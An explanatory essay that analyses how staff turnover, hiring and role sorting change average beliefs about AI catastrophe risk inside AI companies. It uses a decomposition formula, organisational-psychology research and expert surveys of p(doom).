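# How Hiring, Role Sorting and Departures Shape Beliefs About Risk Inside AI Companies

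## How a company's average belief can change when nobody changes their mind

People who work at AI companies disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI is. Some think it has a serious chance of killing everyone or escaping human control for good, while others think the chance is close to zero. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, hire quickly, move staff between teams and lose people to rivals, so the mix of views among their staff keeps changing. The average view at such a company may therefore shift because different people work there, even if nobody has changed their mind.

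Suppose that at a company of 100 people, ten put the risk of a catastrophe at 50% and ninety put it at 10%, so the mean is 14%. If the ten resign, the mean drops to 10%. If the company then hires 100 people who each put the risk at 6%, the mean across all 190 staff drops to 7.9%. The mean has fallen by more than two fifths, although nobody has changed their estimate.

A "risk belief" is a person's estimate of how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or permanent loss of control. People in the field often give theirs as a single probability and call it their p(doom). Surveys define the outcome and the period differently, so someone can, without contradicting themselves, answer 5% to a question about extinction this century and 15% to a question about extinction or loss of control at any date. Averages are therefore comparable only if they come from the same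 question.

A group's average belief can change because its membership changes, which is called a composition effect, or because people who stay change their minds, which is called a within-person change. Most real shifts will involve both, and simple algebra can separate them.

### Splitting the change into its parts

A company's average belief at the start and end of a period depends on three groups of staff. Stayers are there at both the start and the end, leavers are there only at the start, and entrants are there only at the end. People who both arrive and leave within the period count toward neither average. S₀ and S₁ are the stayers' mean belief at the start and at the end, L is the leavers' mean at the start, and E is the entrants' mean at the end. The leavers' share of the initial staff is l, and the entrants' share of the final staff is e.

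At the start the company consists of stayers and leavers, so its mean is

M₀ = (1 − l)S₀ + lL = S₀ + l(L − S₀).

At the end it consists of stayers and entrants, so its mean is

M₁ = (1 − e)S₁ + eE = S₁ + e(E − S₁).

Subtracting the first from the second gives

M₁ − M₀ = (S₁ − S₀) + e(E − S₁) − l(L − S₀).

The first term is the within-person change in belief among stayers. The second is the effect of hiring people whose beliefs differ from the stayers', and the third is the effect of losing people whose beliefs differed from theirs. If entrants and leavers hold the same beliefs as stayers, no amount of turnover changes the mean.

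In the example, the ninety stayers put the risk at 10% throughout. The leavers are a tenth of the initial staff, and the entrants are 100 of the final 190, or 52.6%. The table calculates the terms in percentage points and adds a variant in which the same people leave and join, but every stayer's estimate rises from 10% to 12%.

| Term | Nobody revises | Stayers move to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Stayers: S₁ − S₀ | 0 | +2.0 |
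| Entrants: e(E − S₁) | 0.526 × (6 − 10) = −2.1 | 0.526 × (6 − 12) = −3.2 |
| Leavers: −l(L − S₀) | −0.1 × (50 − 10) = −4.0 | −0.1 × (50 − 10) = −4.0 |
| Change in the mean | −6.1 | −5.2 |
| Final mean | 7.9% | 8.8% |

In the variant, the company's average fell by five points even though everyone who stayed grew more worried. An observer who saw only the two averages would conclude that staff had become calmer, which is wrong for everyone who stayed.

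The entrants' term also differs between the columns, although the entrants are identical, because the formula compares them with the stayers' final mean, which also differs. Another baseline would divide the total differently. The terms therefore account for the total consistently, but they don't each measure the effect of a separate cause.

Still, the formula limits how far turnover can move the mean. Departures change it by the leavers' share of the staff multiplied by the gap between their average belief and that of everyone else. If 1% of a company leaves, the mean can't move by more than one percentage point, and it moves that far only if the leavers were certain of catastrophe and the stayers were certain of safety. With a gap of 40 points, it moves by 0.4 points. A handful of resignations from a company of thousands therefore barely changes the mean, which is why OpenAI's headcounts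 matter for judging the effect of its 2024 departures.

At a company that is growing fast, recruits can make up a large share of the staff. If the staff triples over the period, recruits are at least two thirds of the final total, so even a modest gap between their average belief and that of the stayers shifts the company average a lot. In the example, the resignations moved the average more than the hiring did only because the leavers' beliefs were so far from everyone else's. A gap of 7.6 points for the recruits would have had the same effect as the leavers' gap of 40 points.

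The data for the formula are hard to get. Two anonymous staff surveys give only M₀ and M₁. Researchers can calculate the stayers' change only if they can link each person's two answers, and the leavers' gap only if someone surveyed the leavers before they left. When only some staff answer a survey, the average can also change because different people responded, even if nobody joined or left the company.

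### What the mean hides

The mean also may not be the best measure. In the example, the median, the belief of the person in the middle, starts at 10% and stays there after the ten resign. It drops to 6% only when the hundred recruits arrive. Hiring therefore explains the whole change in the median, while the resignations explain about two thirds of the change in the mean.

The spread changes more than either. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, falls from 12 percentage points to 2. At the start, one employee in ten puts the chance of a catastrophe at 50%, but by the end nobody puts it above 10%.

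It is not clear whether a wide spread of views helps a company. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, reviewed two decades of research on workplace diversity and found that mixed groups have more conflict, less cohesion and higher turnover, but that research also associates them with more innovation and better strategic decisions. Most of that research concerned differences such as age, sex and education. It gives some reason to expect that a company loses something useful when its spread of opinion narrows, though how far this applies to opinions about risk is a guess.

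An average also counts everyone equally, although some employees have more say in a company's decisions than others. Suppose five executives decide whether to release a new system, and two of them are among the ten who put the risk at 50%. Both leave, and people who put it at 10% replace them. Under majority voting, the outcome may not change, because the two would have been outvoted anyway. If all five must agree to a release, the company has lost the two people who might have blocked one. Jackson and Chung describe a line of management research, the upper echelon perspective, which starts from the idea that the make-up of the top team has important consequences for strategy. A survey of all staff might not show a complete change of view among the executives.

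People with different risk beliefs can also end up in different roles, which is called role sorting. A safety role consists mainly of preventing harm from AI systems, and a capabilities role consists mainly of making them more able. If the ten worried staff work in a safety team and the other ninety work on capabilities, the company's mean is still 14%, but the two groups have means of 50% and 10% and may rarely meet. The formula also works for a team, with a transfer counted as a departure from one team and an arrival in the other. Both teams' averages can therefore change in a year when the company's average doesn't.

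### Schneider, Hirschman and Yudkowsky on who leaves

The arithmetic doesn't explain why leavers should differ from stayers, but organisational psychologists have a long-standing answer. Benjamin Schneider argued in "The People Make the Place" (1987) that an organisation's character comes much more from its people than from its structure, and that three processes make those people steadily more alike. *Some Differences Make a Difference* (Jackson, Brett and colleagues, 1991) describes these processes. People look for employers whose members seem similar to themselves (attraction). The members who screen applicants also like people similar to themselves and tend to admit them (selection). Once newcomers and existing members know each other well, pressure builds on anyone who fits poorly, and that person tends to leave (attrition). Researchers call the prediction that members grow more alike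 the homogeneity hypothesis.

AURA Lab's *Attraction-Selection-Attrition Framework*, a teaching summary, illustrates the cycle with an imaginary start-up. Risk-loving engineers start the company and hire engineers who sound like them, and the cautious recruits leave within a year. Five years later, the company needs careful operators but has none, and it doesn't understand why.

Schneider's model predicts that the spread of beliefs in a company will narrow, but not whether the average will rise or fall. If a company loses its most worried and least worried staff in equal measure, the average stays the same. It moves only if one side loses more people, and that would be the side that started in the minority. Average worry would therefore fall in a company where most staff were relaxed to begin with, and rise in one where most were worried.

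In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that a member who thinks an organisation is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and argue (voice). He worried that the people who care most about quality are often both the ones who would argue hardest and the first to leave when they have somewhere better to go. Easy exit can then leave an organisation without its best critics when it most needs them. Loyalty matters in his account because it keeps these people there long enough to complain.

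The leavers' term does not capture any influence that the leavers would have had on their colleagues. If ten worried people would have persuaded some of the other ninety had they stayed, their departure lowers the company's average by more than the four points in the table. Surveys cannot measure this extra difference, because it is a rise in the stayers' mean that never happened. It could also be zero, if they would have persuaded nobody.

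The version that people in AI safety tend to know comes from *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk and reasoning. He wanted to explain reports that cults often become more convinced after a prophecy fails. The conventional explanation is cognitive dissonance, a within-person change in which members who have given away their possessions can't bear to have been wrong, so they talk themselves into believing more strongly. Yudkowsky instead proposed a composition effect, by analogy with a method physicists use to cool a gas. They hold atoms in a trap whose wall is slightly higher than the average atom can climb. Occasionally an unusually fast atom escapes with a disproportionate share of the energy, so the remaining atoms are colder on average even though none of them needed to slow down.

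Yudkowsky compares the doubters in a cult to the fast atoms that escape during evaporative cooling. In *When Prophecy Fails*, by Festinger, Riecken and Schachter, one member of the group walked out immediately when the flying saucer failed to land. Yudkowsky guesses that this member was relatively sceptical and had been restraining the others. He adds that once the moderates have gone, the remaining members hear arguments from only one side and may push each other towards more extreme beliefs. In that case, the departures shift the group's average belief directly, and the people who stay shift it further by changing their minds.

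Yudkowsky also concluded that groups should be slow to eject dissenters, because once the oddest person leaves, someone else becomes the oddest. Keeping one articulate person who disagrees with everything makes milder disagreement less conspicuous, though he warned that this theory "may not have served me too well in practice". A reader replied beneath the essay that a lone contrarian could just as well become the example nobody wants to resemble, in which case two or three would do more good than one.

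*Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* offers anecdotes as evidence: the split among Ayn Rand's followers after her affair with Nathaniel Branden came out, and a mailing list that moved left after a few members insulted the libertarians until most of them unsubscribed. Nobody measured beliefs before and after in either case. The evidence for the puzzle itself may also be weaker than it seemed in 2007. Another comment under the essay quotes a 2011 Slate article by Vaughan Bell, which reported that none of the later studies of failed prophecies found the surge of recruiting that Festinger had predicted, and that most groups made only minor adjustments to their beliefs. The mechanism can operate without cults, but it needs a better test.

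The analogy also doesn't determine whether the average belief about risk rises or falls. At a company where most staff think the danger is small, the most worried people may be the ones who leave after a scandal, which lowers the average. But if most staff joined because of the danger, the "fast atoms" who leave could be the people who think it is overblown, and the average would rise.

### Tests of Schneider's model

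Schneider's version has been tested the most of the three. Decent evidence shows that people in one organisation resemble each other more than they would by chance. In a review of earlier work, *ASA Theory*, Billsberry (2004) reports that Schneider and three colleagues (1998) compared the personality profiles of 12,739 managers from 142 American organisations and found that the profiles differed significantly by both employer and industry. But because the study measured the managers at only one time, it can't show whether they were alike when they arrived or became alike afterwards.

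Jackson and colleagues avoided that problem by studying characteristics that a job can't easily change. They followed 939 executives on the top management teams of 93 American bank holding companies from 1985 to 1988, and recorded their age, length of service, level of education, subject studied, college attended, military service and experience outside finance. Executives in the same bank were more alike than executives from different banks. Joining a bank's management team doesn't change someone's degree subject or military record, so conformity can't explain most of the similarity, and the remaining explanations are selection and attrition.

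The results on departures support the model less than they first appear to. Teams with more mixed backgrounds had higher turnover, and differences in mix accounted for 22% of the variation in turnover between teams after allowing for age. Among individuals, though, how much a person differed from teammates accounted for only about 4% of the variation in who left. Jackson and colleagues had pointed out beforehand that a mixed team could lose people in two ways: the people who didn't fit in might leave, or friction might make the team unpleasant for everybody and raise everyone's chance of leaving equally. In the second case, the leavers are no different from the stayers, so the leavers' term in the formula is zero and high turnover doesn't change the average. The gap between 22% and 4% suggests that much of the turnover was of the second kind.

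The results on who joined the teams were also mixed. Teams that filled vacancies from inside the firm ended up more alike, as the model predicts. But executives who resembled their superiors were no more likely to be promoted to the highest posts. Only 5% of those eligible got such a promotion during the study, so it could easily have missed a real preference.

Bretz and Dreher (1990), in *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis*, found no evidence that departures left a company with more similar personalities. They studied the records of 529 managerial, professional and technical staff whom a multinational oil company had hired between 1964 and 1966. The company had given each of them a 300-item personality test within their first two years. Over the next fifteen years 355 left and 174 stayed, and most of the departures seem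 to have been voluntary. If misfits leave, the 174 should have been more alike than the original intake. Bretz and Dreher compared early, middle and late leavers with stayers on ten personality scales and found no significant differences in either the averages or the spread. They calculated that the sample was large enough to detect an effect explaining as little as 1% of the variation.

This working paper covers one company, but its null result deserves weight because the sample was large and followed for a long time. The result applies only to attrition, since the company had already hired everyone in the sample.

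In a later study, *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (2018), In-Sue Oh and colleagues tracked the personalities and careers of employees at three South Korean companies. The companies were in manufacturing, banking and pharmaceuticals, according to the Fox School of Business' *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?*. The researchers measured five broad traits, including extraversion and neuroticism. Employees within each company became more alike through attraction, selection and attrition, most clearly in extraversion. Selection, the hiring stage, contributed most to making colleagues similar, while attraction contributed most to making the companies different from one another.

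If AI companies are at all like these firms, the choices recruiters and interviewers make may explain a shift in average belief better than dramatic resignations do. A fast-growing company also hires many more people than it loses, which suggests the same conclusion.

Billsberry's own study complicates the attraction stage. He measured values, which are closer to beliefs than personality is, among 621 people who had applied to nine British utility companies. He compared them with people looking for similar work elsewhere, with the employees they might have joined and with the companies' senior managers. Applicants seemed to be choosing a kind of work rather than an employer. They shared values with others in their line of work, but after allowing for that, Billsberry found no sign that a company attracted people who shared its particular values.

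AI companies may well differ, because water and power companies are unlikely to inspire strong feelings about their mission. But the result is still a reason to take role sorting seriously. A company's average belief could depend heavily on how many safety and capabilities jobs it advertises, even if each kind of job attracts applicants with the same beliefs at every company.

### Selection and socialisation

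The main alternative to all of these explanations is socialisation, in which a job changes the beliefs of the person who holds it. The formula's term for within-person change captures this only for stayers. The entrants' mean is measured at the end of the period, when some of them have been at the company for months. The 100 recruits in the example could all have arrived believing 10%, like everyone else, and come down to 6% after six months of working with optimistic colleagues. The table would look the same, but the 2.1 points attributed to hiring would be entirely due to socialisation. Similarly, leavers may have held typical beliefs at the start of the period and changed their minds shortly before they resigned.

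To tell the two processes apart, researchers need to know what people were like before they took the job. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy, 2025) uses a national survey that measured the personalities of a representative sample of German workers in 2005, 2009, 2013 and 2017. The researchers split the sample into people who joined an occupation, stayed in it or left for another, and tested each process on the group where it should appear. For every pair of people, they calculated a personality distance from 0 for identical answers to 90 for opposite ones. The average distance was about 23.

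All three effects appeared, and all three were tiny. People with more similar personalities went into more similar occupations, but personality, age and sex together explained only about 0.3% of the differences in people's occupations. In the 2005–2009 data, two people who both stayed in an occupation were 22.85 points apart in personality on average, while a stayer and a leaver were 22.90 points apart. That gap of 0.05 points is statistically significant because the comparison covers more than a million pairs, drawn from fewer than 11,000 people. The widest gap in any period was 0.35 points. Socialisation brought two people who spent four years in the same occupation about 0.45 points closer than a pair in entirely different fields, after allowing for how alike they had been at the start.

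So selection, attrition and socialisation all operate at once, at least for personality, and none of them clearly has the largest effect in these figures. Rossetti and colleagues studied occupations rather than employers, so their results are more relevant to the difference between safety and capabilities roles than to the difference between two AI companies.

Research on other kinds of group supports both selection and socialisation. The University of Kansas' *Study finds our desire for 'like-minded others' is hard-wired* (2016) describes field research on friendship. An outside psychologist called the research convincing evidence that friends are alike more because they were already similar than because they influenced each other. Billsberry recounts a case in which socialisation changed opinions. Theodore Newcomb studied an American women's college with a strong liberal tradition, where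 many students from conservative homes adopted liberal attitudes to win acceptance from their classmates.

The distinction between opinions and traits matters because most of the tests above measured personality, and Jackson and colleagues measured backgrounds. Neither is a good proxy for beliefs about risk. Jackson and Chung note that psychological characteristics correlate only weakly with demographic ones. Personality also changes slowly, whereas an argument or a demonstration of a new model can change someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe in an afternoon. Studies of personality therefore probably understate how much a workplace can change beliefs about risk.

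They may also understate selection. A person who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone has a strong reason to avoid a company that builds it, or to join one in the hope of making it safer, while an extravert has no comparable reason to choose one oil company over another. Bretz and Dreher found no evidence of selection on personality and suggested studying attitudes, values and interests instead.

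## What surveys show about beliefs in safety and other roles

If people choose jobs partly by how dangerous they think AI is, those who work on safety should be more worried than those who build the systems. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to a direct test. Field asked 111 AI experts to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and grouped the experts by whether they worked in AI safety, academia or industry. The table gives the average answers to seven of the statements. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

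| Statement | Safety | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
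| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers and people in industry differed by two points, on a scale spanning four points, on whether the risks are overstated. They also disagreed about whether people could switch off a misbehaving AI and whether current methods lead to AGI, but hardly differed on whether advanced AIs would develop a drive for self-preservation. So the groups seem to disagree mostly about how soon such systems will arrive and whether anyone could stop them. People in industry were at least as firm as safety researchers in rejecting the idea that safety work wastes time.

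These answers don't show how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 10%, but mostly hears people claim 50%, can consistently say that the risk is overstated. In the whole sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

The sample is also very small. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, which would be about ten of 111 people, but their averages probably come from seven people. Field's percentages for each group are consistent with a total of 86 people, and every safety average in the table is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7). The industry averages are consistent with 14 people. If one of the seven safety researchers had answered 5 instead of 1 on whether the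 risks are overstated, the group's average would have risen from 1.57 to 2.14.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the two-point gap between the safety and industry groups. If answers vary as much within each group as they do in the whole sample, that gap has a margin of error of roughly 1.1 points. On the same assumption, the 0.3-point gap between academia and industry has a margin of about 0.7 points, so those two groups may not differ.

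It is less clear whom the seven represent. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also supported the study, so safety staff at OpenAI or Anthropic might answer quite differently.

### Universities and companies

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed survey answers collected in June and July 2024 from 4,260 people who had published AI papers. Of these, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or government. People in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. As their biggest worry, people in firms named hype more often than others did (7% against 4%) and jobs slightly more often (9% against 7%), and almost none named the environment. O'Donovan and colleagues don't report how often each group named existential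 risk, their category for catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI.

Katja Grace surveyed authors at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the *FAQ* that her research group, AI Impacts, published in October 2025, she reports that the 2023 respondents in industry and in academia both gave a median chance of at least 5% that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. That fits the small difference between academia and industry in Field's data, although one group's median could have been 5% and the other's 10%.

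"Industry" can cover an engineer at an online shop as well as a researcher at OpenAI. The Hungarian business site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the newest round of Grace's survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The survey's authors think that staff at the companies building the most capable systems are probably under-represented, because these companies publish less and less in the places where the survey found its names.

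Portfolio also cites the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts who repeatedly forecast AI progress. The panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. They differ on how fast AI will progress, not on how dangerous it will be, and company heads may differ from their own staff as much as from outsiders.

### The biggest worry and the chance of catastrophe

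Only 3.4% of the answers to O'Donovan and colleagues' open question named existential risk. In the newest round of Grace's survey, 51% of researchers put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 10% or more. These results can both be right, because the open question recorded what respondents chose to mention, while Grace's survey asked them how likely a given outcome was.

O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The answer shows a person's top worry, but not how likely they think the other risks are. If every researcher put the chance of extinction at 10% but worried more about fake news, which is already common, nobody would name extinction. Someone who puts the chance at 1% may still name extinction because nothing else would be as bad.

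The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers, because some of their 51 categories covered closely related worries. Alignment and control, which means keeping AI in line with human values and under human control, accounted for 4.0% of answers, advanced AI for 2.0% and disempowerment for 1.0%. Together with existential risk, these make up at most 10.4%, because one answer could fall into as many as three categories. The most common worry, malicious use, accounted for 10.6%. Some of the people counted under alignment and control probably had more ordinary failures in mind, so the true share worried mainly about a catastrophe lies somewhere between 3.4% and 10.4%.

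Asking for a probability of extinction requires an estimate from people who may hardly have considered the question, and O'Donovan and colleagues object that it treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. The Swedish site Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a newspaper survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, some of whom said that far too little is known for any estimate. Someone with that view who has to enter a number may pick 5% or 10% because it sounds cautious. But Grace doubts that people enter 5% when they mean something tiny, since 0% and 1% would be more natural choices.

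In the newest round of her survey, the same group of researchers answered both kinds of question. Portfolio reports that 83% thought AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. Researchers can therefore rank everyday harms well above a catastrophe and still give the catastrophe a one in ten chance. The open question may better predict what staff bring up at work, but only the probability question measures a risk belief.

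### Safety leaders and other researchers

In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers working on AI safety and existential risk gave their own probabilities before an invitation-only conference. Their median was 25%, well above the medians in Grace's surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

| Group and date | Outcome | Median | Mean |
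|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of AI papers, October 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no end date | 5% | 16.2% |
| Authors of AI papers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | The same | 10% | 18.3% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The safety leaders gave higher answers even though their question had an earlier deadline, which should have lowered their answers. None of them gave less than 5%, and only about a quarter gave 14% or less. They also answered more than a year after the most recent group of authors, during a period of fast progress, which may explain part of the difference.

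But the groups overlap a lot. In the December 2024 survey, 26% of researchers put the chance at 25% or more, so about a quarter of ordinary AI researchers were at least as worried as the typical safety leader. Grace's team had invited almost 20,000 people. If the answers were even roughly typical of everyone invited, several thousand of those people held beliefs that would not have stood out at the safety conference, and most of those several thousand presumably worked on something other than safety. The most pessimistic answers in the Nordic survey, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at the same Swedish university.

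Small changes in the question can shift these numbers considerably. In 2023, Grace's team also asked people to assume that machines had become better and cheaper than humans at every task, and to give probabilities for five kinds of outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* records that the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, against 16.2% for the question in the table, so the highest answers must have been lower or rarer. One reason may be that people had to divide 100% among five outcomes.

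Answers about disempowerment are also hard to compare, because two people can expect the same future and give different probabilities depending on how they define it. One of the safety leaders put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not even be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it.

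High probabilities are common when catastrophe is defined more loosely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a financial loss of that size is far less severe than human extinction. The paper reports on 272 experts who rated 24 risks in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

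AI researchers' median answer in the table doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but a modest shift in opinion, or a slightly different set of respondents, could have caused this. The mean rose by only about two points. Many people answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of respondents say 10% or more. That share was between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% across all three wordings in 2024.

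The two surveys can't distinguish these explanations. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10%, so part of the rise could come from a change in who responded.

### Who answers and who refuses

Non-response bias distorts a survey's results when the people who answer hold different views from those who don't. An obvious concern with Grace's surveys is that worried researchers are keener to take part, which would make the field look more worried than it is.

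Grace's team tried to keep people's views on AI risk from affecting who responded to the 2023 survey. They wrote individually to around 20,000 authors, described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", offered about $50 and sent many reminders. About 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey, so few people can have quit over the questions about extinction. AI Impacts also points out that only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so at most roughly that share could have come from the AI safety community.

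Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought very little or only a little about that social impact. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because they fear extinction, yet their median was also 5%. Excluding the enthusiasts therefore does not change the 2023 median.

But that check can't detect people who stayed away because they thought the whole subject was silly or harmful. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, did something similar. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined to answer, objecting that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". A vague invitation can't prevent this once someone has opened the survey, and Grace estimates that around 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any.

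In 2024, Grace gave people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why. Twelve used it, and two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions, such as a fear that long-term risks would draw attention away from present ones. From this very small sample, she suggests that perhaps 10% of non-respondents refuse because of their views, though she thinks the true figure is lower.

If Grace is right about the 10%, these refusers would make up 8.5% of everyone invited, given the 2023 response rate of 15%. If they would all have answered 0%, and the other nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the true median would lie at about the 45th percentile of the answers she received. She reports that the answer at this percentile is still 5%, so a few people like Dietterich don't change the result.

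A broader bias would matter more. Suppose that a share p of researchers would put the risk at 10% or more, and that each of them is r times as likely to answer as anyone else. The share that appears in the survey is then

q = rp / (rp + 1 − p), so that p = q / (q + r(1 − q)).

In the 2024 survey, q, the share of respondents who were worried, was 51%. If worried researchers were one and a half times as likely as others to answer, the true share would be 41%. It would be 34% if they were twice as likely and 26% if they were three times as likely. Even a tiny bias would therefore bring the median below 10%, but worried researchers would be rare only if the bias were very large.

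Other differences in who responds bias the results in both directions. In 2023, women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People whose first degree was from Asia were also less likely to respond, but those who did gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues has a similar problem. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The analysis includes only 4,260 people, about 4% of the 99,516 invited. They assume some self-selection, but it isn't obvious whether people who agree to a survey about responsible AI would be more or less worried about extinction than those who ignore it.

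The conference survey's sample was more clearly self-selected. The organisers chose whom to invite, and the published figures cover only people who answered and agreed to share their answers. One critic complained that the guests came largely from a single school of thought and represented perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field. The survey fairly describes opinion in that circle, but it can't show what safety staff in general believe on average, let alone those at one company.

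### Why safety staff might be more worried

Safety researchers seem more worried about AI risk than other AI researchers. Selection or socialisation could explain the difference, but learning the arguments about AI risk may also both make people worried and lead them to safety jobs.

Selection could produce a large gap even if very few worried people moved into safety. In a group of 1,000 researchers with the same views as those in the 2024 survey, 260 would put the risk at 25% or more. If 3% of those 260 and 0.5% of the others took safety jobs, the safety staff would include about eight worried researchers and four others. Two thirds of the safety staff would then be worried, compared with about a quarter of everyone else, even though about 252 of the 260 worried researchers would work on something else. A wide gap between roles is therefore weak evidence of how worried the rest of a company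 is.

The safety researchers in Field's survey provide weak evidence for selection. An AI safety fellowship probably attracts people who already care about the subject, so their concern is unlikely to have begun there. But nobody measured their beliefs when they applied, and an earlier course or job may have prompted their concern.

Socialisation could widen the gap from both sides, since safety staff spend their days looking for ways AI systems fail, while capabilities staff mostly see them improve. The surveys described so far don't measure the same person's beliefs before and after a year in either job.

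Field favours the third explanation. Only 21% of the sample knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek things like self-preservation. The more familiar people were with the term, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. Of those who knew "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems as they become more capable), 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of those who knew less about it. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

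The evidence for that is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. And some of these terms circulate mainly among people who take the danger seriously, so knowing them may be a sign of belonging to that community.

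Field also ran an experiment, which is a better way to separate cause from correlation. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading a short passage. Field randomly assigned each participant one of four passages: Stuart Russell on the problem of controlling AI, Bill Joy on the dangers of other technologies, Leopold Aschenbrenner on a dramatic near future, or a magazine article that didn't discuss AGI or existential risk. Worry rose slightly overall, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects.

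This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. Only 87 people got past the reading, around 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Five minutes of reading is also a poor test of what a month of study would do.

Grace's data are more informative here because they include many more respondents. Researchers who had thought a lot about the impact of smarter-than-human machines gave only somewhat higher probabilities than those who had thought about it less. If thinking about the subject were enough to give an average researcher the views of a typical safety researcher, the difference should be larger. This makes exposure alone a less likely explanation for safety researchers' views, but "a lot of thought" could mean anything from reading popular articles to years of technical reading.

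Sceptics often argue that agreement among safety researchers is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, because most people who disagreed never entered the field. People rarely devote their careers to a danger they consider imaginary, so a survey of specialists in almost any danger will find that they believe in it.

The same objection applies to the people who build AI. If the people most worried about AI avoid jobs building it, developers' agreement that the risk is small is also weak evidence. Developers also have salaries and shares at stake, and safety researchers have grants and reputations at stake. Field adds, following the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, that skill in building AI doesn't make someone an expert in its safety, just as most software developers are not security specialists.

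Selection doesn't show that either group is wrong, but it does mean that we have to judge which is right by evaluating their arguments rather than counting the believers in each role. People whose views changed against their interests, such as a safety researcher who came to think the danger was small, would be more informative than a headcount. Researchers would have to survey the same people more than once to find them.

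### A survey that could separate the explanations

None of the surveys above drew a representative sample of any single AI company's staff. Field's industry group had about 14 people, and the larger surveys sampled paper authors rather than employees. A petition such as the staff letter of July 2026 is no substitute, because it doesn't show what staff who didn't sign believe.

In a useful staff survey, an outside body would ask everyone who accepts a job, before they start work, what they believe about AI risk and how well they know the main arguments. It would repeat the questions every six months, whenever someone changed teams, and after they left. Each person would have a code, held outside the company, so that researchers could link their answers without managers being able to identify them. Different explanations for staff beliefs predict different results.

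| Explanation | When people are hired | After a year in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Worried people choose safety work | Safety recruits are already more worried | The gap stays about the same |
| Safety work makes people worried | Recruits to both roles are equally worried | A gap opens |
| Knowledge of the arguments drives both | Recruits with equal knowledge are equally worried | Worry rises with what people learn, in either role |

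More than one explanation could be true, in which case the survey would show how much each contributes. The third is the hardest to test, because people who are already worried may seek out the arguments. The company could test it by offering a serious course on AI risk and choosing at random who takes it first. If those who took it became more worried than those still waiting, the course probably caused the difference. Transfers between teams would also provide evidence, especially when managers moved people for reasons unrelated to their views.

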